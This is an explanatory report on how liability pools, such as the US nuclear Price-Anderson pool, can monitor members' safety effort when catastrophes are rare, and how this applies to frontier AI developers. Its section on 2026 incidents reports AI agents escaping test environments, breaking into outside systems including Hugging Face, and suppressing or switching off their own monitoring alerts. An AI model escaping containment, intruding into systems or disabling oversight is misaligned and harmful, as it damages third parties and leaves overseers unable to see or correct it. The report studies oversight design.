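# Monitoring Safety Effort When Catastrophes Are Rare: Peer Oversight among Frontier AI Developers

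## Why members of a liability pool must watch effort rather than losses

A liability pool is a group of firms that share, by agreement or by law, the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes. The owners of commercial nuclear reactors in the United States belong to one under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, so the owner of a reactor in Georgia may have to help pay for an accident at another company's reactor in Illinois.

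Money for victims comes from two sources. Each plant site carries $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers will sell. If damage to the public exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors (those with at least 100 megawatts of generating capacity) split the excess equally per reactor. Their payment is called a "retrospective premium" because it is due after the accident rather than in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives a maximum of $158.0 million per reactor for each accident, or $165.9 million with a 5% surcharge that the law allows. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so a full assessment would take more than six years to pay.

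These amounts rise with inflation at least every five years. The ceiling before the 2023 adjustment was $131.1 million, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments* (2023). In July 2025 the pool had 95 members, made up of 94 operating reactors and one that no longer runs, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors. The shared layer came to about $15 billion. NRC (2026) counted 95 operating reactors the following March, so the pool may have gained a member since.

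Suppose an accident does $10.5 billion of damage to the public. The site's own insurance pays $500 million, and the remaining $10 billion falls on 95 reactors at about $105 million each. The company that ran its plant badly pays $105 million for that reactor. So does a company whose only reactor stands two thousand miles away and has a spotless record. Once the accident has happened, the careful owner can do nothing about its bill. Its one chance to reduce the bill comes earlier, through the conduct of the other owners, and this is the reason to watch them. (American owners do so through a body they set up for the purpose, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.)

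The Congressional Research Service knows of no accident since 1957 that did more damage to the public than the site insurance could cover, so pool members have not yet had to pay. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers paid about $71 million of the $140 million available at the time.

### Joint liability, moral hazard and the judgment-proof problem

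Under joint liability, several parties are responsible for the same harm. In its harshest legal form, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Price-Anderson is milder, since each reactor's operator owes only that reactor's share, up to a ceiling. Either way, the other members pay part of the cost of one member's carelessness.

Economists call the result moral hazard, meaning that a firm has less reason to take care when others bear part of the cost of harm and cannot see how much care it takes. For example, a precaution might cost $200,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of that $10 billion bill by one in ten thousand. On average it would save the pool $1 million a year, far more than it costs. But the owner of a single reactor pays only a ninety-fifth of the bill, so it would save only about $10,500 a year. On that calculation it will not buy the precaution.

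Let a firm spend *e* on effort, and let *p(e)* be the probability of an accident that costs *L*. A firm that bears the whole loss minimises *e + p(e)L*, so it keeps spending until another dollar of effort would save less than a dollar of expected loss. A firm in an equal pool of *n* members minimises *e + p(e)L/n*, so it stops once another dollar would save the pool less than *n* dollars of expected loss. With 95 members, it skips any precaution that would save the pool less than $95 for each dollar spent.

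Real owners have stronger reasons to take care than this, because an accident also destroys their own plant. But they share part of that loss too. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and the only supplier is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear utilities it covers.

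The other owners could restore the incentive by charging careless members more or excluding them from the pool, but either way they would need to know who is careless. None of them would find it worthwhile to check alone, since each would also gain only about $10,500 a year from having the precaution in place at someone else's reactor. Together the 94 would gain almost $990,000 a year, so an inspector is worth hiring if they share the cost, even where no single owner would hire one.

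Limited wealth also distorts a firm's incentive to take care. A firm is judgment-proof when it could cause more harm than its assets can cover. A company worth $5 billion that could cause $50 billion of harm has only $5 billion to lose, so it has a financial reason to treat the danger as a tenth of its true size. Cristian Trout points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that for large companies this problem matters only in catastrophes, which are what a liability pool is for. The usual remedy is to make such firms buy insurance, so that the insurer charges them every year for the expected loss, including the part they could never have paid themselves. Trout cites studies of environmental liability as evidence that judgment-proof firms do take less care and that compulsory insurance can help. But the premium rewards care only if the insurer can see the care and adjust the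 price to it, so compulsory insurance still requires monitoring.

A pool has more assets than any one member, but they are still limited. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 involved releases from three reactors, and its damages have passed $90 billion, according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. A similar accident at one American site would exhaust the industry's liability at $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide what happened next. An owner who never owes more than $165.9 million per reactor for each accident has no reason, as a pool member, to care whether one accident at another plant costs $20 billion or $200 billion. Because retrospective premiums are promises to pay later, members also have reason to watch whether the others will still be solvent when payment is due.

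### Car claims and reactor inspections

A car insurer can do most of its monitoring by counting claims, without watching anyone drive. Suppose it has 100,000 customers and one in twenty makes a claim each year. With 5,000 claims a year, it can quickly tell if one type of driver crashes twice as often as another, and it charges individual drivers more at renewal if they keep crashing. This is outcome monitoring, which judges people by the harm that occurs.

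Now suppose, again only for illustration, that each reactor has a one in ten thousand chance per year of an accident big enough to reach the shared layer. Among 95 reactors, such an accident would happen about once a century. A plant twice as dangerous as its neighbours would very probably operate for its whole life without one, as they would. Its clean record is some evidence of its safety, but far too little to set its premium.

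In some industries, a long delay between exposure and lawsuits makes matters worse. Trout gives the example of asbestos, where exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to mass lawsuits decades later. By then, raising the responsible firm's premium may be pointless because the firm may have gone out of business.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, an earlier paper on the nuclear precedent, expects any insurer of rare catastrophes to model how accidents happen and inspect its customers, because it has too few losses to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool of insurers that sells the $500 million site policies, already works this way. It has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and inspects plants regularly, and its premiums depend partly on an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on the inspections. In this input-based monitoring, the insurer judges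 a plant by what its operator does to prevent harm, before any harm occurs.

*Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants* (Gudgel, 2023) reports a relationship between insurance premiums and key measures of nuclear safety. This is consistent with insurers improving operators' conduct, but the same pattern could also appear if insurers merely charged safer plants less.

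Unlike counting crashes, inspecting effort relies on signs such as procedures, test reports and staffing figures, which a firm can produce without making the effort. Liability creates another weakness. Members of a pool share legal bills, and a firm can shrink its bills without preventing any harm, for instance by destroying records of its negligence. Trout regards this gap between harm and liability as the most severe way insurance can fail as a regulator. He favours strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove fault, partly because it gives lawyers fewer ways to reduce a firm's liability and so makes real prevention the better investment.

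### Proposals for a pool of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, could cause losses larger than they can pay for, and they have no record of catastrophes that anyone could use to price the risk. Trout argues in three works that they should borrow from the nuclear arrangement. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer whose market would grow if the law required insurance. His 2024 paper lists him as an independent researcher, and he states that his employer did not fund the 2025 article.

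The 2024 paper deals mainly with who should be liable. Trout would make developers liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict, exclusive (victims could claim only against the developer) and capped. He argues that a cap need not encourage carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what any firm can pay, so he thinks the law would improve on the present position if it set the cap well above developers' means and required them to insure up to it. In his view, raising the cap far beyond something like $200 billion would reduce the amount of AI development without making it more careful.

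He also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium turns a distant cost they discount into one they must pay every year. He mentions a mutual only briefly, as one way to stop a monopoly insurer from abusing its position.

By 2025 the mutual had become Trout's preferred outcome. He proposes a narrow legal requirement covering only the few frontier developers and only specified catastrophes. Each developer would need cover of roughly $2 billion or more, and the policy could not leave out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms or the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers would otherwise exclude. The law would also bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they leave no outsider with money at stake and a reason to check the developer's work.

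He concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might cover some hundreds of millions of dollars at a yearly price of 6–10% of the sum insured, and that the market would probably fail much past $500 million. The average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million in 2025 for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3%, so AI developers would pay twenty to thirty times as much per dollar of protection. Some of that gap presumably reflects real danger and some reflects insurers' ignorance, which they can reduce only by examining how the developers work internally.

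Because commercial insurers will not sell enough coverage, Trout wants policymakers to encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return its surplus to its members. He also wants policymakers to threaten a compulsory scheme run by the insurance industry if developers do not form one. He finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators involve mutuals, and he attributes this to aligned incentives, better information about members and peer pressure.

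His own analysis also contains an objection to the case for a mutual. Where courts judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry can hold down claims by keeping standards low. It might even oppose a member that wanted to raise its standards, because that would make the others look negligent. Strict liability removes that motive, so the case for a mutual depends a good deal on which liability rule comes with it.

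*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, takes up the proposal. Its listed contributors include staff of large insurers and brokers and individuals from OpenAI and Anthropic, though being listed does not imply endorsement of every claim. Developers would "effectively insure each other against catastrophic risk" through an industry mutual. Traditional insurers would contribute expertise but not most of the money, and government would back the mutual, as Congress does for nuclear power. The report also suggests a rule closer to Price-Anderson's retrospective premium, under which the rest of the industry would pay the remaining damages if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer that caused it.

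Such a pool would have fewer members than the nuclear one. If five members shared losses equally, each would bear a fifth of every loss. In the earlier example, each member would then gain $200,000 a year when another member took the precaution, compared with $10,500 for the owner of a single reactor. Moral hazard would be weaker and the motive to monitor much stronger. But to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, the five developers would have to pledge $3 billion each, and they would have to find the money just after an AI catastrophe, when customers and investors might be leaving all of them at once.

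Trout attributes the nuclear industry's self-regulation not only to the pooling of risk but also to peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of government action. AI developers already share at least a common stake in public trust. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every developer, which amounts to implicit joint liability without a contract.

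No formal pool appears to exist. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues still described a mutual as something the industry might build. By their account, most of the risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) fell under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies whose premiums had never accounted for it, and some insurers had begun to exclude it.

If frontier developers formed a pool, they would at first have no useful loss record, and each would have a large stake in the others' diligence. They would need to know how to monitor effort when the catastrophe it guards against almost never happens, which indicators to rely on, and how easily a member could improve those indicators without becoming any safer.

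## Estimating risk from a clean loss record and from near misses

Members of a new pool would probably start with each other's loss records, which are easy to collect. Frontier AI developers would all have clean records, and some might ask for lower premiums on that basis. Statistical methods can quantify how little a clean record proves about a developer's risk.

### The rule of three

Suppose a firm has the same probability *p* of a catastrophe every year, independent of other years. Its chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small. This is an example of the rule of three, under which the 95% upper bound on an event's probability is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event.

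After ten clean years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30% on the annual risk of catastrophe. (The exact figure is 26%, since the approximation is rough when *n* is small.) A firm with a one in four chance of catastrophe every year would still have a clean record after a decade about one time in eighteen. Pooling several firms' records helps a little. Five developers with ten clean years each have 50 between them, which lowers the bound to 6%. But that bound applies to the average firm, and four careful firms and one dangerous one could easily have produced the same 50 years.

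The nuclear pool has much more experience. Its 95 reactors add 950 reactor-years each decade, so a clean decade lowers the bound to about 0.3% per reactor per year. To show that a pool-level accident is as rare as one in 10,000 reactor-years, the owners would need 30,000 clean reactor-years, or more than three centuries of operation.

A short clean record can fit very different estimates of risk. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986 after 24 successful shuttle launches. *The Problem of Prevention* (Benoît and Dubra, 2007) reports that, by then, estimates of the chance of a catastrophic failure ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The rule of three puts the upper bound after 24 launches at about 12%, so the record was consistent with both estimates and with much higher risks.

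The economists Benoît and Dubra focus on how a clean record affects the people who have it. In their model, a manager does not know how often faults arise and decides each year how much to spend on catching them before they cause an accident. After each year without a fault, the manager has reason to think faults are rarer and, under conditions Benoît and Dubra consider plausible, spends less on care.

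They also show that people overreact to good experience when they start out knowing little. Suppose two managers both put the chance of a fault at 1%, the first based on the equivalent of 1,000 past trials and the second on the equivalent of 100. After 100 more trials without a fault, the first manager's estimate falls to 0.91% and the second's to 0.5%.

As evidence that this happens, Benoît and Dubra cite two accident investigations. The Kemeny Commission, which investigated Three Mile Island, concluded that years without harm to the public had turned a belief that reactors were safe into a conviction. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that shuttle managers often accepted a risk because earlier flights had survived it. Two case histories and a theoretical model give a pool some reason to worry about a member that has gone a long time without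 trouble, and to avoid cutting its premium automatically, though they cannot show how fast care declines.

### Telling a careless firm from a careful one

A pool doesn't need to know each member's exact risk if it can tell which members are careless. Suppose a careful firm has a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The pool knows these figures but not which type a given member is, so it starts by assuming a 50% chance that the member is careless.

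The pool can use Bayes' rule to update the odds that a firm is careful, multiplying them by how likely the evidence is if the firm is careful, divided by how likely it is if the firm is careless. A careful firm has a 99.5% chance of a clean year and a careless one has a 98% chance, so one clean year raises the odds by only about 1.5%. Over ten years, a careful firm stays clean 95.1% of the time and a careless one 81.7% of the time, so a decade without a catastrophe lowers the probability that the firm is careless from 50% to about 46%.

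To reach odds of 20 to 1 that the firm is careful, the pool needs about 197 clean years (ln(20) ÷ ln(0.995/0.98)). No firm keeps the same practices for that long. AI developers replace their best models within months, so even last year's record partly reflects systems they no longer use.

Near misses are events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. Because they are more common than catastrophes, they provide evidence faster. Suppose they happen 100 times as often, so that a careful firm averages 0.5 a year and a careless firm averages two. If they arrive at random, the chance of a year without any is 61% for the careful firm (*e* to the power −0.5) and 14% for the careless one (*e* to the power −2). The chances of two such years in a row are 36.8% and 1.8%. Two years without a near miss give the same odds of 20 to 1 as 197 years without a catastrophe.

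Over two years, 63% of careful firms will have at least one near miss, but the pool can still learn from the number of near misses. Each one multiplies the odds that a firm is careless by four, and each year that passes divides them by about 4.5. Starting from even odds, one near miss in two years leaves odds of 5 to 1 that the firm is careful, and four near misses in two years leave odds of nearly 13 to 1 that it is careless. For a typical careful firm, the odds in its favor would take a little under four years to reach 20 to 1.

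All this depends on firms reporting their near misses. If the careless firm has two near misses a year but reports only a quarter of them, the pool receives 0.5 reports a year, the same as from an honest careful firm. The timing of the reports looks the same too, because a random quarter of randomly timed events is also randomly timed, so more years of data will not distinguish the firms.

| Evidence | Chance if the firm is careful | Chance if it is careless | Odds that it is careful, starting from even |
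|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years without a catastrophe | 95.1% | 81.7% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 197 years without a catastrophe | 37.3% | 1.9% | 20 to 1 |
| 2 years without a near miss | 36.8% | 1.8% | 20 to 1 |
| 2 years without a reported near miss, when a careless firm reports a quarter | 36.8% | 36.8% | 1 to 1 |

The example also assumes that rates stay constant, that near misses happen independently, that the pool knows the two rates, and that no firm's rate falls between them. Relaxing any of these assumptions would usually weaken the evidence.

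The most important assumption is that near misses and catastrophes share causes, so that a firm with four times as many near misses also has four times the risk of catastrophe. This assumption can fail if firms differ in how well they contain an event that has already started. Suppose two firms each have one near miss a year, but a near miss becomes a catastrophe one time in 200 at the first firm and one time in 50 at the second. Their yearly risks are 0.5% and 2%, as before, but counting near misses cannot reveal the difference.

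### How the nuclear regulator weighs near misses

The NRC deals with part of this problem by estimating how close each event came to disaster. Its Accident Sequence Precursor Program grew out of the Three Mile Island accident and a 1975 study of reactor risk. Staff read plant operators' event reports and NRC inspection reports. If something has already gone wrong, such as a plant losing its outside power supply, they calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. If a piece of equipment was out of order, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

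An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor at one in a thousand, according to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. (For events that begin with a plant upset rather than a faulty component, the threshold at some plants is higher.)

The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Operators filed 165 event reports that year. NRC staff judged that 24 deserved analysis, and nine of those were precursors. The tenth came from an inspection finding about an emergency generator that failed during a test at the Waterford plant. The operator had issued no event report for that failure.

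The report gives some support to the idea of shared causes. Hunter traces the precursors that were linked to inspection findings and had a large effect on risk mostly to inadequate procedures and weak programmes for fixing known problems. A careless operator would probably have more of both. But natural events, mostly hurricanes and high winds, caused five of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. The NRC also counted a precursor for each of the Sequoyah plant's two reactors when a generator failed there in 2023, although it found no deficiency in the operator's performance apart from a minor violation that it could not tie directly to the failure. Precursors measure danger whatever its cause, so a pool that wants to measure care has to find out why each one happened.

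Even near misses are rare at any one reactor. Roughly 95 reactors had 74 precursors over ten years, or about one per reactor every 13 years. The South Texas plant had only one precursor before 2024, in 1993, and then had three in one year. A pool that ranked plants by precursor counts would have placed it among the best in the country for three decades, then moved it abruptly towards the bottom without much evidence that the operator's care had changed as sharply.

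Weighting the events by severity makes data scarce again. Two of the 74 precursors account for about 65% of the total risk, and both began with a loss of outside power. Counting every precursor equally lets the other 72 dominate the pool, though they carry only about 35% of the risk, while weighting them by risk leaves, in effect, two events in ten years from which to judge the whole industry.

Hunter finds no statistically significant increase in precursors of any type and takes this as a sign that operators manage risk effectively. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. With about seven precursors a year, chance alone would move the annual count by two or three in either direction, so a modest real increase could easily go undetected.

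### Why more reports can mean better safety

A near-miss count depends on how many events happen, how many the firm notices and how many it reports. A firm that improves its monitoring and encourages staff to speak up can report more events even if fewer happen.

In its *Universal Registration Document 2022*, EDF, which runs France's nuclear power stations, describes a fall in declared safety events from 752 in 2021 to 683 in 2022 as an improvement. It may well be one, but the same fall would have occurred if plant managers had declared about 9% fewer of the events they knew of.

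Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, tried to separate the two explanations. French plant managers must declare every "significant safety event", most of which are small departures from the operating rules. Declaring one can hurt the manager, for example if their pay depends on the plant's safety record, but hiding one is risky because inspectors may find it.

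Their model of this choice shows how a firm might report only a quarter of its events. In a simple case, the firm knows about all its events, and an inspection is equally likely to uncover any fraction of them. Inspectors fine the firm for each event they find beyond the number it reported. The firm then minimizes its own expected costs by reporting a share of 1 − *c*/*f*, where *c* is the cost of reporting one event and *f* is the expected fine, meaning the fine per event multiplied by the chance of an inspection. If reporting costs $75,000 and the expected fine is $100,000, the firm reports 25% of its events. If the expected fine rises to $300,000, it reports 75%.

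A liability pool that raises a member's premium for each near miss it reports increases *c*, the cost of reporting. In the model, this gives the member a reason to have fewer near misses and also a reason to hide more of them. Both lower the reported count, so the pool cannot tell how much of the fall comes from fewer near misses. Raising the penalty for hiding is safer because it increases both care and honesty, but the reported count may then rise or fall, so it is still a poor guide to whether the policy worked. Bizet and colleagues also cite a Norwegian study of environmental rules in which fines increased self-reporting but more frequent audits did not.

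To test what happens in practice, the researchers used differences in local oversight. Since 2006, French law has required a commission of local politicians, environmental groups, plant workers and scientists near every nuclear station. The commissions cannot fine anyone, but they meet with plant managers, and the richer ones hire independent experts and publicise the findings. Their yearly budgets ranged from about €4,000 to nearly €200,000. The data covered 234 reactor-years from 50 reactors between 2008 and 2015, with an average of about 13 declared events per reactor each year.

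Reactors whose commissions had up to €50,000 a year declared 13.5 events on average, while those whose commissions had more than €100,000 declared 10.6. But the larger budgets may not have caused the difference, since a commission that thinks its plant discloses too little might ask for more money. Bizet and colleagues therefore looked for budget changes unrelated to the plant. They used mistakes that the *départements*, the French equivalent of counties, had made in forecasting their own revenue, which affected how much money the commissions received two years later.

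With this correction the sign reversed, and larger budgets led to more declared events. The paper's abstract reports a 1% increase for every €2,000, but its results section reports a 1% increase for every €1,000. The two figures seem to come from different versions of the estimate. The larger effect comes from comparing each reactor only with itself over time and is significant only at the 10% level, while the smaller one is significant at the usual 5% level.

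The researchers then checked whether plants had become less safe, which would also have increased reports. They looked at automatic reactor shutdowns, which a manager cannot hide because the plant stops producing electricity, and at output lost to breakdowns and unplanned maintenance. Neither changed significantly. They concluded that reports increased because plants were reporting more honestly.

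This evidence is suggestive but fragile. Unplanned uses of emergency safeguards, which are also hard to hide, did fall as the commissions' budgets grew, which would imply some real improvement in safety. Taken literally, though, the estimate means that about €7,500 a year would eliminate such uses entirely, which is hard to believe. An earlier abstract of the project, Bizet's *Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring*, reported the opposite main result, that better-funded commissions had fewer declared incidents.

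A later version by Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, uses records back to 1978 and again finds that local monitoring improves compliance with little or no direct effect on safety. The study therefore supports the claim that closer oversight can increase reports without increasing danger, but it is weaker evidence that oversight leaves safety unchanged.

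Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen, in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that US nuclear plants farther from the NRC's regional office have more safety incidents and staff with less emergency training, even though inspectors work at each site daily. This suggests that distance affects safety itself. If distance mainly made problems easier to hide, the distant plants would presumably show fewer incidents. But remote plants may also differ from others in ways besides distance.

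### Estimating what inspectors miss

Firms hide or overlook some events, and inspectors miss others. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to model how often plants broke the rules and how often inspectors failed to notice. He allowed for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. He used the model to rank plants by their tendency to break rules, compare inspectors' detection rates and ask whether undetected violations were related to "abnormal occurrences".

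A made-up example shows what such a model can and cannot estimate from inspection counts alone. Suppose that one inspector finds eight violations at plant A and four at plant B, and that a second inspector, visiting under the same conditions, finds four and two. Evidently the second inspector notices half as much as the first, and plant A has twice as many violations as plant B. But these counts do not show whether the first inspector finds every violation or only 40% of them. To estimate the total, the analyst must add assumptions, for example about the statistical distribution of violations. Bizet and colleagues criticise Feinstein on this point, arguing that his results depend on strong assumptions that economic theory does not supply.

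Differences between inspectors can also distort comparisons between plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the NRC find out why its regional offices differed in how they identified and resolved findings, and the NRC agreed. A member of a liability pool could therefore look careless partly because its inspector was more observant. This problem affects inspection grades as well as near-miss counts.

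A pool could estimate under-reporting more simply if it had an independent source of incidents. Suppose outside researchers discover 12 incidents at a firm, three of which the firm had already reported. That suggests the firm reports about a quarter of its incidents, so the pool can multiply the firm's reported total by four to estimate the true total. The method assumes that outsiders are as likely to discover an incident the firm reported as one it concealed or never noticed. If they mostly find conspicuous incidents, which firms also report, the pool will underestimate the total. The NRC's 2024 data allow a rough version of this calculation, since operators had filed reports on nine of the ten precursors that NRC staff identified, but ten events are too few to estimate the share precisely.

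### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments meant to be sealed off, and had got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Meta has also said that its AI systems broke into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that every major AI lab had identified the problem, which would include Google.

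On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out.

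These incidents are the closest thing the industry has to near-miss data. The figure of 80 does not prove that OpenAI is the most careless developer, because it comes without the number of tests OpenAI ran. Losing control 80 times in a million tests is very different from losing control 80 times in a thousand. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The state counts the Hugging Face attack as one, though about 700 agents allegedly took part, and another developer might count the same events differently. Nor are the incidents graded by severity, as the NRC's precursors are. Grading them would require a model of how an escaped agent could go on to cause a catastrophe and which safeguards would have to fail on the way.

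By the state's account, OpenAI gave the figure to the Attorney General's Office, which was investigating the company and had subpoenaed it. NPR notes that the number is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, so the public count was too low. A similar investigation of Anthropic, Meta or Google might produce a similar figure or a much smaller one, and nobody outside those companies knows how far off their public counts are.

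How the incidents came to light is more informative than how many there were. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state also says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that it has refused to describe all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's Office.

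If the account is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring of its tests was weak in July 2026, regardless of how many incidents other developers had. This evidence is similar to the automatic shutdowns that Bizet and colleagues used, because a developer can't easily hide a breach that the victim notices. Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, say they found their own incidents. This is mildly reassuring about their ability to detect such events, but less so if they only looked after the Hugging Face attack had made the danger obvious.

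One OpenAI incident shows how a record can look clean because an incident has not yet been disclosed. OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to a complaint reported by IBTimes UK. The admission was part of a wave of disclosures that followed the Hugging Face breach in July, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A pool member who tallied public incidents at the end of June would have missed it. The wave resembles the French pattern, in which closer scrutiny increases the number of reports, and does not show that the agents became more dangerous.

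Some incidents may also reflect a shared supplier more than any one developer. ITPro has linked incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by one testing firm, Irregular. If that link is right, the three cases partly share a cause and are poor evidence for ranking the developers. Each developer is still responsible, because it chose the contractor and could have checked its work.

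It is also uncertain whether test incidents predict the catastrophes that a pool would pay for. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup. Anthropic says the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. On that evidence, test incidents greatly overstate the danger of any one session with a released product, but developers run released products far more often than tests, which could offset a factor of 100. Testing also has its own risks. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards while training and experimenting with its models. A catastrophe during testing would probably have much the same causes as the Hugging Face breach.

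A developer may have disclosed no incidents because it is careful or because its logs are poor. This ambiguity may get worse over time. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit that cites both. A broken generator at a nuclear plant does not interfere with its own inspection, but if AI agents can interfere with the systems that record what they do, a developer's near-miss count could fall because its agents had become more dangerous.

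## Choosing which signs of effort to watch and how much to stake on them

A member's near-miss count can fall because it has become more careful or because it is keeping worse logs, so a pool needs other signs of effort too. It could collect many, including staffing figures, test reports and the results of surprise drills. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how someone who cannot see another party's effort should choose among such signs, and how much money should depend on them. Most of their examples involve employers and workers, but a pool has much the same problem with its members.

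### Which signals deserve any weight

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved the basic rule, called the informativeness principle. In his model, a principal (here, the pool) pays an agent (a member) whose effort it cannot see but whose outcome it can. A further signal can make both of them better off if and only if it contains evidence about effort that the outcome does not.

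The formal test uses the probability *f(x, y; a)* of seeing outcome *x* and signal *y* together when the agent makes effort *a*. The signal is uninformative if this probability can be written as *g(x, y)* × *h(x, a)*. Effort then appears only in *h*, which does not contain *y*, so someone who already knows the outcome learns nothing more about effort from the signal.

A pool usually goes another year without a catastrophe, which is very weak evidence of how careful its members were. Almost any sign that careful and careless members show at different rates will therefore add information about their effort, and Holmstrom remarks that even the most casual supervision can benefit both parties.

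His model is more useful for deciding how much weight to give each sign, because rewards and penalties should grow with the strength of the evidence about effort. Suppose careful members fail a surprise emergency drill 10% of the time and careless ones 40%, while 45% of careful members and 55% of careless ones have fewer safety staff than the industry average. A failed drill then multiplies the odds that a member is careless by four, but below-average staffing multiplies them by only about 1.2, so much more money should depend on the drill.

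A signal the member can't influence can also deserve weight because it explains the outcome. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's machine may break down because of a part he maintains or a part he doesn't control, and finding out which part failed improves his contract. The causes of near misses and the number of tests behind an incident count deserve weight for the same reason.

Holmstrom's principle holds for any informative signal, however noisy, provided that the signal costs nothing to collect and use. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out that it is hard to quantify the benefit of a more precise signal and compare it with the cost. Holmstrom's proof also assumes that the agent chooses between slightly more and slightly less effort. A member might instead abandon a whole safety programme, and *The informativeness principle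 without the first-order approach* (2018) derives a new condition that covers such large changes.

### Paying for inputs or for outputs

Drills and staffing are signs of input. The alternative is to penalize members for output, meaning the harm itself. Economists have compared the two kinds of scheme for decades (e.g. Maskin and Riley, 1984, *Input versus output incentive schemes*). In Lazear and Rosen's (1981) account of wages, paying for input is generally better because it protects workers from bad luck. But if employers cannot check input well, workers will shirk, and paying for output may be worth the extra risk.

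Harris and Raviv (1979) find no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about the average result and not about how much it varies. If such an agent bears the whole loss, it already has every reason to take the right amount of care.

This result doesn't help a catastrophe pool, because its members share their losses and none could pay for a whole catastrophe alone. The pool therefore has to rely mostly on inputs, even though they are harder to measure.

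### Rules on conduct or liability after harm

Lawmakers face a similar choice between requiring precautions in advance and letting victims sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares the two based on what firms and authorities know about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm in full, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

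Liability usually has the advantage in knowledge and running costs. A firm tends to know its own risks better than an authority does, and liability lets it choose its own precautions. Courts also have to examine its conduct only when someone has been harmed and sues. But liability works much less well when a catastrophe would exceed the firm's assets, and worse still if victims may never trace the damage to its source.

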